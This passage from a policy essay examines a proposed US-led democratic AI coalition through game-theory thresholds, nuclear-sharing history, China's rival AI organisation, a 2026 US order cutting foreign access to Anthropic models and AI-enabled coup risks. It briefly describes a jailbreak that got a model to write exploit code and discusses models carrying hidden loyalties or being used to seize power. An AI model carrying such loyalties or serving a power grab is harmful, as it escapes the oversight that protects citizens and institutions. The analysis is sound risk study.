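| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| The coalition promises more | 14 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| The state has chips on its own soil | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0.20 |
| A rival makes a better offer | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Chips on its own soil and a better rival offer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0.60 |

Having chips on its own soil helps the state more than a larger promise does. If the coalition cut off access to its models, the state could use the chips to run open-weight models and keep some of the value of membership. This protection would fade as the chips aged. If R fell from 5 to 3 over a few years, q would again have to be fairly high, about 0.43.

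But the same chips weaken the coalition's control. The state could seize them, rent them to Chinese companies, or leave the coalition and keep them, which is the danger O'Keefe saw in sharing hardware. The US government seems aware of this, since its November 2026 rule makes an exception for some American-owned customers in the five countries that now need chip licences. An American-owned data centre is safer for the United States but gives the host less to rely on if the arrangement fails.

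Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could use this vulnerability by housing many of its own chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Fearon similarly argues that rising powers sometimes gain by giving away part of their new strength, because this makes others less afraid of them.

Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today. An amount of computing power large enough to restrain the United States would probably be too large for American politicians to accept. Patell and Guest also think a sufficiently powerful United States might take the chips back by force.

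A more practical approach is to exchange benefits and obligations in small steps. The coalition might deliver some chips to an outside state, wait for that state to tighten its export controls, and then deliver more. Neither side would then have much to gain by cheating at any one step. This works while the coalition's lead is modest. If the coalition expected a sudden jump in power, it could keep its side of the deal until the jump and then stop.

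The value of q also varies by state. The Netherlands could respond to a broken promise by withholding lithography machines, but Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold. Countries that could only receive AI would therefore have the most reason to demand chips, advance payment or some other guarantee. In June 2026, Washington barred even allies from two Anthropic models for 18 days, which gives all these countries a reason to lower their estimate of q.

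### What happened after Atoms for Peace

Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, but the original was quite different. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations, President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would store it and allocate it for medicine, agriculture and electricity, especially in "power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower did not ask recipients to be democracies or to support democracy elsewhere, and he insisted that the Soviet Union take part.

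Eisenhower also spoke after America had lost its nuclear monopoly. He told the UN that the Soviet Union had exploded a series of atomic devices, at least one involving thermonuclear reactions, and that superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. Amodei's coalition would make its offer while it was growing stronger, so recipients would have less reason to expect it to need them later.

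The Soviet Union was suspicious at first but joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it began work in 1957. The bank of nuclear material never became important. Suppliers mostly made agreements with individual countries, giving them research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. Eisenhower had presented the programme as a gift to everyone, but strategic interests shaped who received help. Fuhrmann, a political scientist, later found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies.

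Many countries gained nuclear medicine and trained scientists, but cheap nuclear electricity for poor countries mostly never came. More than 70 years after the speech, Africa still has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. A state considering an AI coalition should therefore discount B as well as q, because the technology could deliver less than expected even if the coalition keeps its promise in good faith.

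Safeguards were weak at first. Eisenhower put off worldwide inspection because he thought trying to negotiate it would create "irritations and mutual suspicions". India showed the danger of this delay. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water for it the next year. The reactor's design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but Canada had not secured the right to send inspectors.

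On 18 May 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from that reactor. Indian officials called it a peaceful explosion and denied that India had broken its word. A 2006 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment called the test cheating. Gerald Warburg, a scholar of American foreign policy, thinks it did more than any other event to make Congress tighten export controls.

India had its own complaint about broken promises. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. After the test, Congress made nuclear fuel exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient's nuclear sites. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. A country that lost access to American frontier AI would have more trouble finding a replacement, because no other democracy has models as strong.

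The penalty did not last either. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* describes how President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh worked from 2005 to 2008 to change rules that the United States had helped create over 30 years. In September 2008, the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from some of those rules at the Bush administration's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India regained access while keeping its weapons, partly because the United States now wanted it as a partner.

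Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help generally spread nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists, which suppliers often considered harmless, raised the risk.

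Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied a different group, countries that ran or were building reactors for electricity. These countries were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, and those that did were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller's explanation is that although a power programme gives a country the means to build a bomb, it also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

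The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because a supplier keeps much less influence by providing a research reactor or training a physicist than by providing a power station that needs foreign fuel for decades. For AI, this favours giving access to hosted models, which the coalition could monitor and withdraw, over handing out weights. But hosted access also gives the recipient the least protection if the coalition breaks its promise.

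The recipient's intentions can change too, as Iran's did. The United States gave Iran nuclear assistance from 1957 until 1979, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. In the 1960s, it supplied a research reactor in Tehran. The 1979 revolution then replaced the shah with a hostile government. From 1988 to 1992, Iran secretly extracted plutonium from fuel it had irradiated in that reactor, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations.

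AI may be even harder to share safely than nuclear power. Using a nuclear power station to help make a bomb takes further steps and equipment, which inspectors can look for. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in a hospital's software could also help an attacker find the same flaws, without any new equipment.

### What China offers instead

China can raise E, the value of staying outside the coalition, without matching everything the coalition promises. China's open-weight models are the most important part of its offer. A ministry that wants to translate documents or answer citizens' questions may not need a frontier model. Once it has downloaded a model, neither Washington nor Beijing can take it away.

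Open weights also raise R, because a coalition member could fall back on them if it lost access to American models. If they raise both E and R by 1 from the starting case, the state should join only if q is above 0.57. If they raised E alone, the threshold would be 0.63. Open weights therefore make the coalition's offer less attractive overall, even though they make joining less dangerous.

China has added diplomacy to this technical offer. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* (2026) reported that China published a white paper on global governance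 while G7 leaders, meeting without China, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

It helped China that Beijing was inviting almost everyone while the G7 was discussing whom to trust. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July. The organisation is open to all sovereign states, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, so members don't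 have to be democracies.

The organisation created by the World AI Cooperation Agreement has delivered little so far. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to do so. The organisation plans to focus on practical partnerships and on building skills and capacity in the Global South. China is short of advanced chips, so it can share models and training much more easily than it can provide large data centres.

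China also has a commitment problem. Its companies can stop publishing the weights of their best models, and Anthropic says some already have. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths during its trade dispute with the United States, which showed that it too will use other countries' dependence as leverage. A government that relied on Chinese cloud services instead of downloaded models would be as exposed to Beijing as coalition members are to Washington.

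Many governments will try to avoid choosing sides, as Singapore and Kazakhstan have by joining both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Chinese agreement in July, four months before Washington began requiring chip licences for both countries. If the coalition lets members keep their Chinese options, they give up little by joining and have less to fear from a broken promise. Otherwise, it has to offer enough to replace those options. Demanding exclusivity would do the coalition the most harm with countries like Brazil, a democracy it would want as a member.

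### Could Beijing itself accept?

China's leaders might refuse the offer even if they were certain that the coalition would keep its word. The 2024 bargain might benefit many people in China, but the Communist Party could lose power under it, so B might be lower than E for the Party. If B were 5 and E were 6, for example, the Party would refuse.

The June 2026 terms require less, but the Party controls China's courts and could not meet the coalition's standards on repression without giving up some of that control. Chinese officials do not appear to have replied directly to Amodei's terms, but they describe American export controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN. They want AI governance centred on the United Nations, which applies no democracy test and gives China a veto in the Security Council.

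China might sign a vague promise against using AI for repression, but that would be a poor reason to give it frontier chips. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, which included commitments on human rights, because it wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Soviet leaders expected the human rights clauses to have little effect. Dissidents cited the clauses to press the government to keep its word, and the authorities jailed many of them. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has never ratified it.

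Removing democracy from the terms would solve only the first problem. China would still have to stop competing before it knew how the coalition would behave, and it would have far more to lose than most outside states. If the coalition broke its promise after China had closed its frontier laboratories, R could be close to zero.

Fearon shows why a declining power might even prefer to fight. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance later. Let c be the cost of war to the declining side, measured against a dispute worth 1 a year, and δ the weight it gives next year compared with this one. It does better by attacking now if:

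δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, the declining side would attack unless c were above 22. The whole dispute is worth only 10 over all future years, so the losses from war would have to be more than twice that to prevent an attack. Losses from a nuclear war probably would be, which gives Beijing a strong reason to hold back. But under the formula, China could consider fighting even if it didn't expect an invasion, because it might fear the peace that a much stronger coalition would later impose.

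Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce that fear by giving Congress more control over first strikes, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and training its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think no single measure would be enough, but Beijing may not need complete reassurance. Chinese leaders don't know whether a decisive lead is possible, whether America will get one, or how America would use it, and they may expect any lead to be temporary, so several partial guarantees could be enough to prevent a war.

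Those guarantees conflict with the goal of spreading democracy. Amodei wanted democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, but an American system that reliably respected China's sovereignty would refuse to help them do that to China's government. The Party would put little value on a pledge not to attack China if the coalition kept trying to bring down its government.

China's government could more plausibly accept a narrower bargain. Both sides would promise not to attack each other, allow some inspection and share warnings about dangerous models, and the coalition would offer civilian benefits without political conditions. Aschenbrenner's proposal is closer to this than Amodei's, although it would still require China to give up superintelligence while the alliance built it. The narrower bargain might reduce the danger of war, but it would not give people in China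 any more protection from their own government.

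## Can allies and citizens rely on the democracy that leads?

In June 2026 the United States cut off all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two of its most advanced AI models. It made no exception for Britain, Canada and Japan, which would belong to almost any coalition of democracies and so might expect firmer promises than an outside state gets. Americans also depend on their government's restraint, because it could use a lead in AI against them.

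### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that Anthropic trusted to use it for cyberdefence, through the Project Glasswing programme. Three days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

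The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials telephoned Anthropic at 1:15 that afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Anthropic asked what the problem was, since the Commerce Department's own tests of Fable had found nothing serious. The written order arrived at 5:21. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, and Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this included its foreign employees.

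Export controls can apply to people inside the United States because the law treats giving a foreigner there access to controlled technology as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

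The government's main reason was the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said the government had reluctantly acted because Amodei would not cooperate. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer model ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

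Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. When it repeated the test on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every company's models over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

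Anthropic had commercial reasons to play down the problem, and the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could check. But even if the jailbreak was serious, nationality was a poor guide to who might misuse it. The order applied to staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards, but not to American criminals. The government probably used export controls because they let it restrict foreigners' access quickly, whereas no law gave it a general power to recall an AI model from Americans.

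Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, could not tell whether the government meant to punish Anthropic or was being extremely cautious about national security. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A grudge against Anthropic cannot explain that request, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

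### How allies reacted

The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption from its curbs on access to Anthropic's AI, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch", and French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could turn off overnight. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo Institute, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at under 5%, compared with 75% for the United States.

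The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. In *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, Gillies and Ma (2026) quote him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and find other suppliers. That is a sensible response for a country that cannot build a frontier model quickly. But it weakens the coalition, because allies that spend money duplicating American systems have less to spend on shared defences.

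Cameron Kerry, acting commerce secretary in 2013, compared the damage with what followed Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that distrust lasted long after the Obama administration declassified documents and added protections for foreigners. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. If the comparison holds, allies will remember the June order for years, though it lasted only 18 days.

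### Evian and the "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. On the last day they had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada supported them, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

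PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cited a source who told CNBC that Amodei wanted the countries to have structured access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components among themselves while excluding China. He also wanted them to cooperate against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He was asking allies to accept the leadership of a government that had cut off their access to his company's models five days earlier.

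Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters about a possible exchange in which democratic countries would set common safety standards in a forum led by the United States, and the standards would help to ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the leaders that democratic governments should make the rules, not companies like his.

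The governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Partners, which might be countries or companies, could use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences. Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Nobody seems to have settled who would qualify or whether Washington could still shut off a partner in an emergency. Without an answer to the second question, a trusted partner's access would be little more secure than Britain's was on 12 June.

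### How the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The phrase meant something different than it had at Evian, because these partners were all American. They were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained under the ban (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

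Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos while the company discussed their access with the government.

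### What became of the scheme

The Evian scheme does not appear to have become a formal agreement by December 2026. In July, the White House strengthened its own control over new releases. An executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". Participation was voluntary, but a White House programme called Gold Eagle made it more like a condition of release, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

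Britain then lost some of its early access to models for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British institute first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In late September, according to Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the White House asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute, arguing that the developers were American and that the United States should test their models first. The newspaper says this request led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1, but the model was already out by then. Anthropic may have acted before the request, or the request may have come earlier than the reports suggest.

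By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give Britain early access without angering Washington.

Allies have therefore regained most of what they lost, but only because the White House allows it. The United States did not sign the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, even though the document lists the Evian meeting among the efforts it builds on. Bitter (2026) observed in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that G7 members are seeking both closer cooperation with Washington and more independence from it.

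### Do democracies keep their promises?

The June order did not break a treaty, because the United States had never promised anyone access to Anthropic's models. Allies would want such a promise before they relied on a coalition, and political scientists have studied for decades whether democracies are more likely than other states to keep their promises. Most of their evidence comes from military alliances, where researchers can see whether members honoured their commitments when war broke out.

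In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds studied alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944. She and two colleagues had already found that states kept their alliance promises about three-quarters of the time in that period. Leaders mostly avoid promises they don't expect to keep, so Leeds looked for what makes them break one anyway. She found that violations were more likely when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed. Democracies broke fewer promises than other states, and great powers broke more.

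Leeds attributes these differences to the consequences of breaking a promise. Democratic leaders may suffer politically at home, while a great power can more easily do without the ally it abandons. The United States is both a democracy and a great power, so the two effects work against each other. A decisive lead in AI would strengthen the second effect. It might also be the kind of change in power after an alliance is signed that Leeds associates with broken promises.

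In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to join their allies' wars. They argue that elections and shifting majorities often replace the people who made a promise with people who never wanted it. The voters who would bear the burden of a war may also care little about a promise to foreigners.

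Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measures. Leeds used data from treaty texts, which show when a promise applies. For example, a state that has promised to defend an ally from attack does not break its word by staying out of a war the ally starts. Gartzke and Gleditsch focused on whether states fought beside their allies, which is a looser test of whether they kept a specific promise. But their explanation does not depend on that measure, and it fits informal arrangements well. An informal arrangement would survive three changes of president about 51% of the time if each new president had an 80% chance of keeping it.

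Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) gives more reason for confidence, arguing that democracies make credible agreements with one another because outsiders can watch their debates, leaders suffer politically for breaking their word, governments change without revolutions, and constitutions make commitments hard to undo. His support is mainly theoretical and historical, so it cannot settle the statistical dispute. But his argument does show what was missing in June, when the government made the decision in private, gave Anthropic no detailed reasons, and did not need the approval of Congress or a court.

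Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested the effect of leadership changes more directly in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). Studying alliances from 1919 to 1989, they found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous one, but democracies were not. This counts against Gartzke and Gleditsch's explanation, at least for formal alliances, and suggests that Canada or Japan need not expect each new president to abandon a treaty.

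The Iran nuclear deal shows how much the form of a commitment can matter. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators warned Iran that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the deal, but renewed American sanctions drove many of their companies out of Iran.

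*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that G7 members have complied with 74% of their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing. The United States has complied with 76%, which puts it in the middle of the group. But G7 commitments are often general, and few require a government to give up anything it badly wants. This record is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States would share a scarce frontier model during a security scare.

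A formal agreement on access would help. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which is hard to get, but Congress can also approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it does for trade deals. Trade agreements, however, usually let a country suspend its obligations to protect its security, and in 2018 the United States cited national security when it imposed tariffs on Canadian steel. An AI agreement with the same broad exception would not have prevented the June order. Allies would gain more from one that required notice and reasons, limited how long any emergency suspension could last, and automatically exempted their own testers and cyberdefence agencies.

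### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Americans faced a different form of the problem earlier in the year. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop these exceptions, in February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work.

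Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They argued that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. That is a serious argument in a democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that Anthropic was claiming the functions of a government.

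But "lawful" allows a lot. A powerful model could combine the personal data that agencies already buy from private companies into a detailed file on almost anyone. The two sides disagreed partly over whether that counts as mass surveillance. Anthropic was trying to use a contract to close a gap that Congress had left in the law.

Anthropic sued, winning one early ruling and losing another. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a separate law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither ruling was final. The case showed that a court could restrain the administration within weeks, but also that a company might remain under a damaging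 penalty for months before learning whether it was legal.

A company's refusal is a weak protection because a government can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

### How a few officials could do without everyone else

An elected president who wants to seize power illegally needs human helpers, just as a dictator does, and that need limits them both. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit even in an established democracy, because a small group could use AI systems to do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians.

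Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to about 82%. Real plotters choose loyal people and frighten the others, so they would have better odds than the first figure suggests. But the number of people needed still matters, even if none of them is especially brave.

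Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone with access to training could hide a loyalty inside a model that the government or army later uses. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, planning or designing weapons. An elected leader could use such systems to weaken opponents and courts gradually, without open military force and while appearing to act legally.

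The argument depends on future AI systems reliable enough to replace a large part of a state. Today's models still make mistakes, and people still run the bases, power stations and factories that a coup would need. American power is also divided among federal agencies, the states and their National Guards, so a plotter would have to control many separate organisations. These obstacles make an AI-enabled coup unlikely soon, but they weaken as organisations automate, which many would probably do just to work faster and save money.

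AI could also refuse to help anyone seize power. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to train systems to obey the law and reject such attempts, and to let outside experts check them for hidden loyalties. A law-abiding AI could be more dependable than frightened officials. But copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so if someone retrains the model or finds a successful jailbreak, all the copies may comply.

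They also recommend that several parts of government share access to powerful systems. For four days in June, Mythos 5 was available to selected American companies and agencies but to no foreign government. Early access for federal testers has a good purpose, but it gives the executive branch a period in which few outsiders know what a model can do. Sharing access with allies could help protect citizens too, because allied institutes and congressional staff who tested the same models could warn the public about abilities that an administration wanted to keep to itself. The September request to stop sharing models with Britain would have removed one of those outside testers.

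The administration has also kept its AI security framework secret. Organisations on both the left and the right asked it to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The rules for deciding who gets a model do not need to be secret, though some details of how the government tests hacking abilities may need to be.

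### Can democracies correct themselves?

Defenders of a democratic coalition can point out that the United States reversed several of these decisions quickly. The June order lasted 18 days, and the request about British testing probably only weeks. A judge temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic within a month of the supply-chain designation. Journalists reported all of it, and more than 170 technology executives published a letter opposing the June order. Anthropic criticised the government publicly, and no one went to prison for it. A Chinese company that openly defied the Communist Party's military plans would have far less protection.

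These examples are encouraging, but the administration, not voters, Congress or the courts, ended the June cut-off, and it did so after private negotiations. The courts would have had trouble intervening, because the 2018 law on export controls exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. Anthropic could still have claimed a breach of its constitutional rights, but a French hospital or Japanese bank that had lost access would have had almost no case. It helped foreigners that the order also hurt a large American company.

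Congress's weak checks on the president lowered America's V-Dem score more than any other factor, but Congress may become more active now that Democrats have won the November 2026 midterm elections. From January 2027, they can use their new strength there to demand documents and question officials about how the government decides who gets frontier models. Whether they do will be a better test of America's ability to correct itself than the June reversal, because Congress can make a correction last.

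The June order was public, and restoring Fable 5 took a day once officials had agreed. But a database on political opponents could stay secret for years, and a government with loyal AI systems might interfere with the elections and courts that should correct it. Amodei therefore proposes safeguards that would apply before any abuse.

### Which safeguards are already law?

American law contains parts of most of Amodei's safeguards, but Congress and the courts wrote nearly all of those parts with human officials in mind. In June, Anthropic asked for a fair process for blocking unsafe models, which the table's last row covers.

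| Safeguard | What exists in the United States | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mass surveillance at home | Police need a warrant for long-term phone location records, and a 2015 law ended bulk collection of phone records by the National Security Agency | A ban on buying similar data from brokers |
| No AI propaganda at home | Spending laws forbid agencies from using funds for unauthorised propaganda | Rules on personalised persuasion by AI |
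| Oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislators | Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Congress receives reports on approved weapons | A binding standard in statute, and any role for courts |
| No autonomous weapons at home | An 1878 law restricts the use of troops as police | A specific ban; the president can also use troops under the Insurrection Act |
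| Equally capable AI for people who face government action | Criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer receive one, and sometimes an expert | Any right to AI, or to a free lawyer in most civil cases |
| A fair process for blocking unsafe models | Export controls and voluntary testing | Published criteria, notice and a right of appeal |

The gap on surveillance would be the easiest to close, because legislators have already drafted a bill to do it. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never passed it. Intelligence agencies and their supporters argued that the bill would deny the agencies information that private companies and foreign governments could still buy.

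The rule on autonomous weapons is the most fragile because it is an internal policy that the secretary of defence can change without a vote, although Congress has required the department to report changes. No law requires the software that might replace soldiers to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. Congress could require the armed forces to buy only systems that testers have shown will refuse such orders, but nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a model will do so under pressure.

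Equal access to AI would be the most expensive safeguard and the hardest to define. If a prosecutor used a frontier model to search millions of documents, a defendant would need the same model, the computing power to run it, and the documents. The US Supreme Court set a limited precedent in 1985, when it ruled that a poor defendant whose sanity was seriously in question must have access to a psychiatrist. Extending that principle to tax audits, deportations and benefit claims would help many more people, but agencies would have to pay for AI that makes their own decisions easier to challenge.

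A president could veto any of these limits, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override. The limits are therefore easiest to pass under a president who has little intention of abusing AI, and they would have to be in place before a less trustworthy one took office.

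## Is the proposal self-serving?

Amodei asks governments to keep advanced chips from China, where many competitors of his company, Anthropic, are based. He also wants compulsory safety tests of the kind Anthropic already runs. In 2024 he urged democracies to scale quickly, which is how Anthropic improves its products. Some critics conclude that the coalition would mainly serve his company. Others say it would mainly serve the United States, which already leads and would gain a moral reason to keep its lead.

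### What Anthropic stands to gain

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026), when Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq, it warned investors that distillation could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper products. In its policy papers, Anthropic calls the same practice a threat to national security. Both claims can be true, but a law against distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue even if it didn't make anyone safer.

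Chip controls also help American buyers, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to someone else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A company buying that much compute gains from having fewer rival bidders.

Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to scale quickly even if China had no AI companies. Current Affairs adds that Amodei profits from dramatic predictions about AI, since Anthropic becomes more valuable when people believe them.

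The policies could hurt Anthropic too. It told investors that the US government might further limit which customers it can serve, that China might retaliate, and that export controls like those of June 2026 might return and cover more models. But Anthropic already refuses Chinese customers, so it has less to lose from a break with China than most technology companies.

### The Fudan critique

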